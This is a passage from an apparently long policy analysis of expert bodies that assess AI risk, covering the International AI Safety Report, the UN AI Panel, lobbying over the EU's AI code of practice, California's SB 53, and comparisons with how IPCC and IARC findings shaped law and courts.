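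Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Salesforce invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Three Panel members therefore work for companies that have invested in one side or the other. The Panel announced the brief without mentioning any recusals. The findings are harsh on OpenAI, so there is no sign that Microsoft's stake softened them, but readers cannot find out whether the Panel member from Microsoft helped write the brief or stepped aside.

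### One scientist, two reports

Bengio's double role has practical advantages. The two bodies can avoid repeating each other's work, and a panel whose members did not know each other and had six weeks to produce a report presumably benefited from a co-chair who had produced one before. He is also the world's most cited computer scientist, so ministers are likely to respond when he contacts them.

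The main drawback is that a government can't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. At least five of the Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have contributed to an edition of the Safety Report, as has Gill. The reports also share a central idea, the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The idea is reasonable, but if Bengio's judgement is skewed, both reports may be skewed in the same way, and there is no third body of similar standing to notice.

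Scope is another difficulty. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because the UN AI Panel would cover wider concerns. The same man had a leading part in both the Report and the Panel. If the critics are right that the Panel gives everyday harms too little space, then neither body covers those harms adequately.

Bengio also has an interest to declare as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own, as a safer alternative to today's agents. A finding that current training methods produce agents with unwanted goals helps LawZero's case for funding. This could count as a conflict of interest under the IPCC's rules, since the organisation he leads might gain. LawZero's first donors included two early backers of AI developers, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

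None of this shows that Bengio has biased either report, and many researchers with no link to LawZero share his concern about agents. He has the final say over the Safety Report but shares power on the Panel with Ressa and 38 others. The simplest remedy would be for someone else to chair the next Safety Report. Failing that, reviewers who have worked on neither report could examine each one before it comes out.

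### Other designs

Several researchers have proposed different ways to build an IPCC-like body for AI.

| Design | Who writes | Who can change the text | Role for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Team under one chair | The team and its chair | Review drafts |
| UN AI Panel | 40 appointed experts | The experts | Seven members are company staff |
| Oxford proposal | 15–20 experts without industry or government ties | 40 states, by two-thirds vote | Advisory council, a few working-group seats |
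| NeurIPS proposal | Working group of AI researchers | Undecided | Conference depends on their money |
| Risk-model body | Several separate modelling teams | Undecided | May supply the first models |

Morse and colleagues wrote the Oxford proposal while the UN was still negotiating. The proposal would have barred anyone whom a company or government currently employs or pays substantial fees, but allowed former employees to serve. Companies would have given their views through an advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The UN chose nearly the opposite approach, which deals with company influence less cleanly.

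Their proposal for dealing with state influence is worse, because governments could rewrite a scientific finding over the scientists' objections, which the IPCC's authors can normally prevent. A council of 40 governments could amend the experts' report if two-thirds, or 27, agreed. No single country could block a sentence, as it can at the IPCC, and dissenters could add footnotes.

Bommasani, who also helped write the Safety Report, thinks such reports summarise evidence but don't create agreement. He wants the NeurIPS conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to try to create it. He suggests three trials: a standing working group, a track for papers that seek common ground, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The trials could start with questions such as which tests of a model count as state of the art, or whether the computing power used in training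 is a sensible trigger for regulation.

The surveys are the most attractive part of the plan because they would show how opinion divides, not only what everyone accepts. The weakness is that NeurIPS, as Bommasani admits, depends extensively on the AI industry for funding. He also admits that industry is well represented among its leaders. He believes NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers, but replacing sponsors would be harder than replacing a reviewer. The plan also wouldn't avoid the overlap between the existing reports, since Bengio sits on the NeurIPS advisory board.

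A workshop of 22 experts considered a more ambitious body, which would compare risk models built by several teams. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes models that trace the chain of steps from what an AI system can do to the harm someone might suffer, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. OpenAI's Critical grade for Astra covers only the start of such a chain. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and a regulator could use that shared result to choose safeguards.

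Participants generally agreed that teams should update their risk models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. They also thought no organisation should both serve a developer and audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first version of each risk model, with outsiders free to challenge it. That would save time but let companies frame the problem.

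Nobody can yet check such models against real catastrophes, because none has happened. The workshop report also compares two modelling methods that its own authors helped to develop, so a future body would need other people to judge the methods. Jackson and colleagues leave open how to protect that body from commercial and political pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from wide participation. They consider this at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

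## What happened when academics drafted rules for advanced AI?

The European Union faced this political problem in 2024, when it asked independent experts to write a code of practice for the companies that build the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report can describe a disagreement without resolving it, but people who draft rules have to decide whether a company must let outsiders test its model, how much time they get to test it, and which harms the company has to look for. Each choice costs somebody money or leaves somebody less protected, and evidence alone rarely settles it. Companies also have more reason to lobby people who write rules than people who summarize research.

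### Thirteen experts and a thousand stakeholders

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious dangers. The code of practice sets out how. The code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign it have to show this some other way.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from volunteers. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria: expertise, the ability to run a large consultation, and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests when they applied. The work was unpaid. These written rules were stricter than any the International AI Safety Report has published about its writers. But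 under the call, the declarations only "might be made publicly available", and the same office vetted and selected the candidates, whereas the IPCC separates nomination from selection. Three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

One of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the chapter on safety and security, under the leaders named in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*:

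| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent designer |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
| Internal risk management | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Anka Reuel, Stanford University; Markus Anderljung, Center for a New American Security, a think tank |

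"Academics" describes this group only loosely. Only two of the nine, Samwald and Bengio, were professors. Rajkumar and Reuel were PhD students, Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Zacherl had worked at DeepMind. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped set up Britain's AISI.

Some of the drafters had also helped to write the documents they relied on. When choosing which risks every company must examine, they considered, among other things, whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk, and they named four examples. One was the interim edition of the Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and Privitera wrote as lead writer. Another came from a UN advisory body on which Schaake sat. The drafters could hardly have ignored these documents, but using them meant counting the same few people's view of the risks twice.

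Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the AI Office received almost 430 written submissions. The chairs issued drafts in November, December and March, and took comments after each. They missed a legal deadline in May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules for these models took effect.

### What changed between the drafts

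The clearest evidence of influence is in the text itself, because several demands are on record and anyone can check which of them succeeded.

The first draft would have required companies to arrange enough independent expert testing before releasing any model with systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, required this only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. The chairs explained that developers had said there were too few qualified testers and feared the rule would turn into a system of official pre-approval, while other participants wanted testing to be mandatory. The chairs also pointed out that companies would remain free to reject the testers' recommendations.

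The third draft tightened the rule again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft was "considerably diluted" overall but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be optional because the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing.

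The paper's request failed. The final text is the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. Companies that sign must use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions:

- The new model is as safe as, or safer than, one that the company may treat as a safe reference. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks.
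- The company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A weakness of the first exception is that a model already on the market when the code was published can serve as the safe reference even if it never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters little at the frontier, where a new model usually scores higher on benchmarks than its predecessors.

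Academics also gained from the rules on testing after release. Companies must give outside evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. They can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are far better than those OpenAI offered safety researchers in 2024, although each company still writes the criteria for choosing its evaluators.

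The companies mostly got what they wanted on discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that every company had to address. Google and Microsoft argued in lobbying papers, in identical words, that it should be optional, and the third draft made it so. The drafters, quoted in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), said they made the change because other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as data protection law, dealt with such risks better.

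The timing suggests the lobbying worked but doesn't prove it. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker systems also discriminate, so the chairs could have reached the same conclusion by reading the law. The final text moves slightly back towards the critics' position. It includes non-discrimination and privacy among the examples a company must draw on when identifying other risks from its model, but the company decides whether they qualify.

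The unsigned paper also asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, because this risk depends heavily on how a product uses the model, but the chairs kept it. The other three mandatory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks.

The most important change for risk assessment norms was to thresholds. Under the second draft, each company was to state what level of each risk would be unacceptable, using "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final version's section on acceptable risk has no common scale. Each company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what models can do, and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI can therefore still decide what counts as Critical, as long as it justifies the choice to the AI Office.

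The drafters told companies how to look for risks but let them decide how much risk to accept. This kept the experts from being accused of imposing their own values on 450 million people. But it also meant that the best-known attempt by academics to write rules for frontier AI didn't settle how much risk is acceptable, which is the question where neutral judges would have been most useful.

### Who could talk to the drafters

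In spring 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving the companies privileged access. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, used confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous.

Model developers met the chairs in separate workshops. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half the total, were American, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations instead took part through large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

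Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which promised developers separate workshops from the start because the code was mainly addressed to them.

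That is a fair reason to ask companies what is feasible, but it doesn't justify withholding their answers from everyone else. The European Commission had promised all participants minutes of the workshops but, according to the campaigners' sources, never provided them. With the minutes, the other groups could at least have answered the companies' arguments.

Google had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but an hour with the chairs gives more influence than a vote on a list of questions. Kroet reports that the US government also intervened, through a letter from its mission to the EU to the Commission pushing back against the code.

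Access seems to have been unequal at the end as well. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of members of the European Parliament objected that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament wasn't consulted on significant late changes. The members said these changes removed provisions on public transparency and weakened others on risk assessment.

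The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. The Commission had hired Wavestone, a French consultancy that won a Microsoft partner award in 2024; Intellera, an Italian consultancy owned by Accenture; and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose paying members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Handling the comments gave them some influence, because a chair with hundreds of submissions may know many of them only from a summary.

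Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. In May 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. The Ombudsman doesn't seem to have published a decision on the complaint. Nobody has shown that a consultant distorted a summary, but outsiders can't check because the summaries aren't public.

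### Do complaints from both sides show neutrality?

Companies objected too. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper and later refused to sign the code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that Andrews quotes, considered even the final version too prescriptive and broader than the Act. A week before publication, the heads of 46 European companies asked the EU to delay the rules for two years.

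The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter answered in a closing statement, where they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. On the burden, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and urged the Commission to keep it that way by updating the Act's threshold for computing power. They also asked for many more technical staff at the AI Office. They didn't mention the workshops. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told companies that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She meant this as a reason to sign, but the rules are supposed to restrain these companies.

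Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a text is about right, because they mostly reflect where each side started. Suppose companies want no outside testing and campaigners want 20 days of it. A ten-day rule will annoy both. If the campaigners had started by asking for 60 days, a 20-day rule would have annoyed both just as much. Each side also gains by complaining whatever the text contains, since the AI Office still has to interpret it and will eventually revise it.

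The companies objected mainly to the code's content, while the campaigners objected to the access as well, so both could be right. The companies' case on content looks weaker. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) notes that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the code largely matched industry best practice. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and wanted strong rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute had used the same fact to criticize the code, because a code built on what companies already do requires little more of them.

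The record of the drafts is better evidence than the complaints. The companies gained on discrimination and kept control of the thresholds, but the text went against their requests on manipulation and, for the most part, on outside testing. Companies that had captured the drafters would probably have done better. But the record doesn't establish that the drafters were neutral, because much of the lobbying was private. The explanations in the second draft were a good start, though they attributed requests to "providers" rather than to named companies. The IPCC publishes each comment with the authors' reply, and the AI Office could do the same when it revises the code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommended a similar step, a public report on the drafting that would cover which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying.

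### The California group

California gave academics a smaller task, advising on rules rather than drafting them. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. He instead sought advice from three experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

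Li would probably have failed the EU's test of independence. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, had invested in her company, World Labs, and she had opposed the bill in print less than two months before the veto. Chayes had worked at Microsoft for more than twenty years before she moved to Berkeley in 2020. The governor who chose them had just rejected the bill, which was the stricter option.

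Their report, published in June 2025, was still tougher than this background might suggest. They warned that some AI harms could be irreversible. They also recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and support independent testing. They took no position on any particular bill.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then expanded a more modest bill, SB 53, citing the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and their staff have some protection if they raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A version from that summer would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. Developers only have to describe how they use outside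 assessors, and they set their own thresholds, as in Europe.

The report clearly influenced the law, but it's hard to say how much. SB 53 already included whistleblower protections before the group published a draft. The bill's wider disclosure rules were added after the final report and closely matched its recommendations. The group may have helped most by giving Newsom a reason to sign a milder law after a politically awkward veto, since he could say that his own experts had recommended its main ideas. Legislators weakened the recommendation on independent testing the most, which would have given academics the most to do.

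The California report and the EU code both favor disclosure, but their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and a vice-chair for the transparency part of the code. Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN AI Panel is not fully independent either.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The EU has since given independent experts a more permanent role. The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities on these models, including how to test them and which ones pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed. They serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European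 Free Trade Association. Academics on the panel include University of Cambridge researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi.

The independence rules are stricter than those for the code's chairs. Members may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and their declarations of interest must be public. This restriction wouldn't stop someone from leaving an AI company and joining the panel a month later. Read strictly, it might also exclude a professor who signs a company's terms to get early access to a model, even though the panel needs that kind of expert.

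The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can, by a simple majority, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or order the company to take measures. Individual panel members may also carry out evaluations for the AI Office. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN AI Panel can trigger a regulator's investigation in this way.

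The panel's independence will matter most when it decides whether to send an alert about a leading company's model. Its access to evidence depends on the Commission. A third of the members can ask the Commission to request documents from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

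## When do governments act on expert assessments?

When the EU's scientific panel sends a qualified alert, the law sets out what the regulator may do next. Most expert bodies have no such power, and once they publish a report, others decide what happens to it. Policy uptake means the use of an assessment in laws, regulatory decisions, court cases or negotiations. A finding can greatly affect one of these and barely affect the others.

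### Measuring uptake

| Kind of uptake | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic legal effect | Check which rules change once the finding appears, without a new decision on the science | Lawmakers chose the assessor in advance, so nobody had to find this verdict convincing |
| Citation by regulators | Count the decisions that rely on the finding | Regulators also cite findings they reject |
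| Use in court | Look at rulings, verdicts and settlements in which it was evidence | Juries give no reasons, and companies settle to avoid risk |
| Influence on negotiations | Trace numbers and phrases from the report into agreements | Governments might have agreed on the same thing anyway |

Counting how often governments cite an expert body can overstate its influence, because governments also cite assessments they disagree with. Bayer's *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC* includes a 2019 passage in which the EPA discussed IARC's verdict on glyphosate in order to say that its own evaluation was "more robust".

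A government's use of an expert report doesn't prove that the report is neutral. When the EPA proposed to repeal its finding on greenhouse gases, it cited a report by five scientists chosen by Energy Secretary Wright, which supported what the agency wanted to do. Governments also ignore many fair reports that arrive late or contain bad news, so being ignored doesn't prove that a report is biased.

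### The 1.5°C report

An IPCC report preceded each of the main climate agreements. The first came out in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention; the second in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol; and the fifth in 2013–14, shortly before the Paris Agreement. This sequence is weak evidence of influence, because governments plan both the reports and the negotiations years ahead.

The 2018 special report on 1.5°C is a better test because its numbers are easy to trace. Governments chose the target in Paris in 2015, when they agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, largely because small island states insisted on it. They then asked the IPCC what that would involve. The IPCC found that net carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050.

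Three years later, at the climate conference in Glasgow, all four governments that had refused to "welcome" the report, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, accepted a decision that repeated the 45% figure and called for net zero "around mid-century". The United States had a new president by then, which explains its change but not that of the other three governments.

The report also affected national law. Within days of its publication, Britain asked its climate advisers to recommend a new long-term target. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament adopted it in June 2019. But ministers had announced in April 2018, before they could read the report, that they would ask for this advice. The IPCC therefore probably influenced the target's level and date more than the decision to set a tougher one.

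Global fossil fuel emissions have since reached new records. They might have been even higher without the report, but its effect on governments' promises is much easier to see than its effect on their actions.

Courts have used IPCC findings too. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That figure was the low end of a range in the IPCC's 2007 report. The range appeared in a chapter, not in the summary that governments approve line by line, but the court gave weight to the fact that governments had repeatedly referred to it at later climate conferences.

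### When governments leave or stall

On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that the IPCC has no exit procedure. To leave, a country stops attending, nominating authors and paying, and the United States had done all three in 2025. Early that year it missed a plenary session for the first time since the IPCC's founding in 1988.

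American scientists kept taking part in the IPCC. A group of universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC and nominated 282 people for the seventh round of reports, 63 of whom became authors, according to *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026). Carbon Brief counts 55 authors at American institutions across the three main reports, while Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives 46, down from 210 in the fifth round. But Pamela McElwee, who helped coordinate the nominations, told Inside Climate News that there were as many Americans as in the sixth round, so most of the decline seems to have happened between the fifth and sixth rounds.

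The government's money and staff were harder to replace. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. In 2024 it gave around $1.8 million, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next largest donor. Charities now help pay for American authors' travel. McElwee said that far fewer federal scientists put their names forward, because they felt they couldn't take on the role. American officials will have no say in the wording of the next summaries. The universities kept American experts in the IPCC, but they can't make the US government use the results.

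Governments that remain members can also make a report less useful by delaying it. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second ends in late 2028. In October 2026, for the sixth meeting in a row, governments failed to agree on when to publish the IPCC's next three main reports. Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest supporters of waiting until after the stocktake to publish the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions.

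Opponents of the faster IPCC timetable say it would politicise the science and leave too little time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the authors, chosen in August 2025, would have less than three years. The workload is a fair concern, but publishing late would be just as political, because the stocktake would then have to judge progress without the latest evidence on climate policy.

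Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the AR7 timetable until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. At least one report will therefore probably miss the stocktake.

### Proposition 65

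IARC's classifications affect the law more directly. In 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to keep a list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list must include those that IARC has identified as carcinogens, which in practice means Groups 1 and 2A, and those in Group 2B with sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. Businesses with ten or more employees must then warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed substance, and private citizens can sue those that don't.

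A hazard classification puts a substance on the state's list whatever the actual risk from exposure, but a business needs no warning if it can show that exposure causes no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. For glyphosate, the state set the maximum exposure that meets this test at 1,100 micrograms a day. Schachtman's complaint that a classification triggers warnings regardless of the actual risk is therefore overstated.

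California added glyphosate to the list in July 2017, a little over two years after IARC's meeting. Monsanto argued in state court that California had handed its lawmaking to a foreign body that Californians could not vote out. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2018 because the voters had chosen to rely on IARC.

A federal judge blocked California's glyphosate warning in 2018, before it took effect, and made the order permanent in 2020. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2023 by two votes to one. Under the First Amendment, states have wide freedom to make businesses publish information only if it is factual and uncontroversial, and most regulators disagreed with IARC about glyphosate. The EPA had also said in 2019 that it wouldn't approve labels with California's warning, which it considered false and misleading.

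Glyphosate is still on California's list, but the state can't enforce the warning that listing is supposed to trigger. The legal hook, a rule that gives a finding legal consequences, worked automatically until a court asked whether other experts agreed.

### Roundup in court

IARC's finding had its largest effects in American lawsuits. More than 100,000 people sued Monsanto afterward, and Bayer has spent about $11 billion on settlements, according to ABA Journal. In the first trial, in 2018, a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20 million.

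That year, Vince Chhabria, the judge in charge of the federal cases, ruled that the plaintiffs could not rely on IARC's classification alone and had to show that glyphosate could cause cancer at the doses people actually receive. He thought their experts' evidence was rather weak but let juries hear it.

The settlements are a poor measure of how convincing IARC was. A company facing tens of thousands of jury trials may settle even if it expects to win most of them, and settling avoids any finding on whether its product causes cancer.

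John Durnell, who has non-Hodgkin lymphoma, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because Roundup's label had carried no cancer warning. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements beyond the federal ones. Lower courts had disagreed on whether this rule blocked lawsuits like Durnell's, and two federal appeals courts had held that it did not (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law bars state failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning. News From The States reported that Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, joined the liberal Ketanji Brown Jackson in dissent.

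The Court decided whose judgement counts without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. The ruling doesn't cover every claim against Monsanto. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) describes it as barring claims over a missing health warning that the EPA had considered and found unnecessary. For those claims, the EPA's view now overrides any conclusion a jury draws from IARC's.

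### Why regulators kept approving glyphosate

Pesticide regulators were much less affected. The European Commission first proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for 15 years, but after a long fight, member states agreed in 2017 to five years. In 2023, member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against another renewal, so the decision passed to the Commission, which approved glyphosate until December 2033. Luxembourg had banned glyphosate in 2021, but a court overturned the ban.

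In 2022, a US federal appeals court found that the EPA had not properly supported its conclusion on whether glyphosate causes cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The EPA withdrew its interim decision, but glyphosate stayed on sale.

The difference between courts and regulators comes mainly from who decides. Pesticide laws in the EU and the United States require the regulator to make its own assessment, and nothing obliges it to follow IARC. The regulator also reads different evidence and may weigh the benefits to farmers. An agency that has already concluded that glyphosate is safe enough would have to overrule its own staff to agree with IARC.

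Thousands of people with cancer have used Roundup, and any of them can cite IARC's finding in court, with lawyers who get paid if they win. Jurors usually can't evaluate studies of mice or DNA, so a finding from a World Health Organization agency helps them decide which side's experts to believe, although Monsanto could cite the contrary findings of a dozen regulators. The plaintiffs needed to persuade only some of the juries to make settlement worthwhile, whereas IARC's supporters had to persuade each regulator.

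IARC's finding did change how European regulators handle evidence. More than a million people petitioned the EU to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals on studies commissioned by public authorities instead of companies. The Commission refused the ban but proposed a law, adopted in 2019, that makes companies' safety studies public by default. The law partly addresses the complaint that outsiders couldn't check what the regulators had read.

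### What makes an assessment influential

The main comparative study is *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson. Its case studies include climate change, acid rain and water management. The editors conclude that assessments gain influence when their audiences find them credible, salient and legitimate, and that involving those audiences in the process often matters more than the final report. The book came out of the same research programme as the framework Cash and colleagues published earlier, so it is not an independent test of that framework. The contributors also judged influence case by case, without a common scale.

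In the early 1990s, European governments working on acid rain policy supplied national data for a computer model at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. The model calculated where cuts in sulphur pollution would protect the most land, and negotiators used it as a starting point for a 1994 agreement to reduce emissions. Governments had less reason to dispute the results because their own experts had checked the inputs.

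Peter Haas, a political scientist, disagrees about how closely governments should be involved in expert assessments. In *When does power listen to truth?* (2004), he argues that science has the most influence when experts reach their conclusions free from political interference and only then present them to politicians. He considers the IPCC too exposed to governments. The deadlock over its timetable supports his view, but the Glasgow decision is harder to reconcile with it, because governments there repeated numbers they had approved themselves.

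The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combined government involvement with a legal requirement that members review the controls at least every four years in light of expert assessments. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for repeated tightening to technology panels, whose many industry engineers knew which refrigerants or solvents could replace the banned ones. Once a phase-out was certain, companies with substitutes to sell also had a reason to say that the substitutes worked.

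IARC would not have let many of those engineers vote. But they were advising on how to carry out a decision governments had already made, not on whether their employers' products were dangerous. An AI panel could likewise use company engineers to work out how to meet a safety requirement.

Laws that specify how officials must respond to an expert finding seem to matter most for how quickly it takes effect. IARC's panel had the same academic standing in California as in the EU, but only California had such a law. Governments' involvement in the assessment matters more where no such law exists and they have to agree with one another. Their involvement doesn't guarantee action, as emissions since 2018 show, and it gives them a chance to delay.

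The effect of academic standing is harder to isolate, because almost every assessment in these studies had respected scientists behind it. Standing alone is not enough, since governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which had it too. It may still help a finding survive a challenge, but IARC's standing wasn't enough to keep California's warning in place once other expert bodies had reached the opposite conclusion. These comparisons also rest on a handful of cases that differ in many ways. For example, a few companies made most ozone-depleting chemicals, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

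### The EU code after August 2026

The EU code of practice has the strongest link to law of any AI text that academics have helped to write, because signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

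The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect that month, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that haven't signed the code are subject to the same powers and can expect more questions. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

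It is too early to judge what enforcement adds. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not fined any frontier developer under these powers. The list of signatories is weak evidence of whether the academic drafters persuaded anyone, since companies had a legal reason to sign and the code let them set their own thresholds. It would be better evidence if a company delayed a release, added safeguards or gave evaluators more time because the AI Office had held it to the code.

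### The International AI Safety Report in policy

The influence of the International AI Safety Report is harder to trace, because the report leaves recommendations to governments. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the findings, names the Australian contributors and says that risk management should improve, but doesn't mention any decision that the report changed. Governments that helped to produce a report will naturally publicise it, so such pages are better evidence that governments support the report than that they use it.

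The best-documented use of Bengio's report is in the EU code's list of mandatory risks. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research topics, also explicitly builds on the report. Bengio helped write both the code and the Consensus, so these uses are weak evidence that his report persuaded anyone new.

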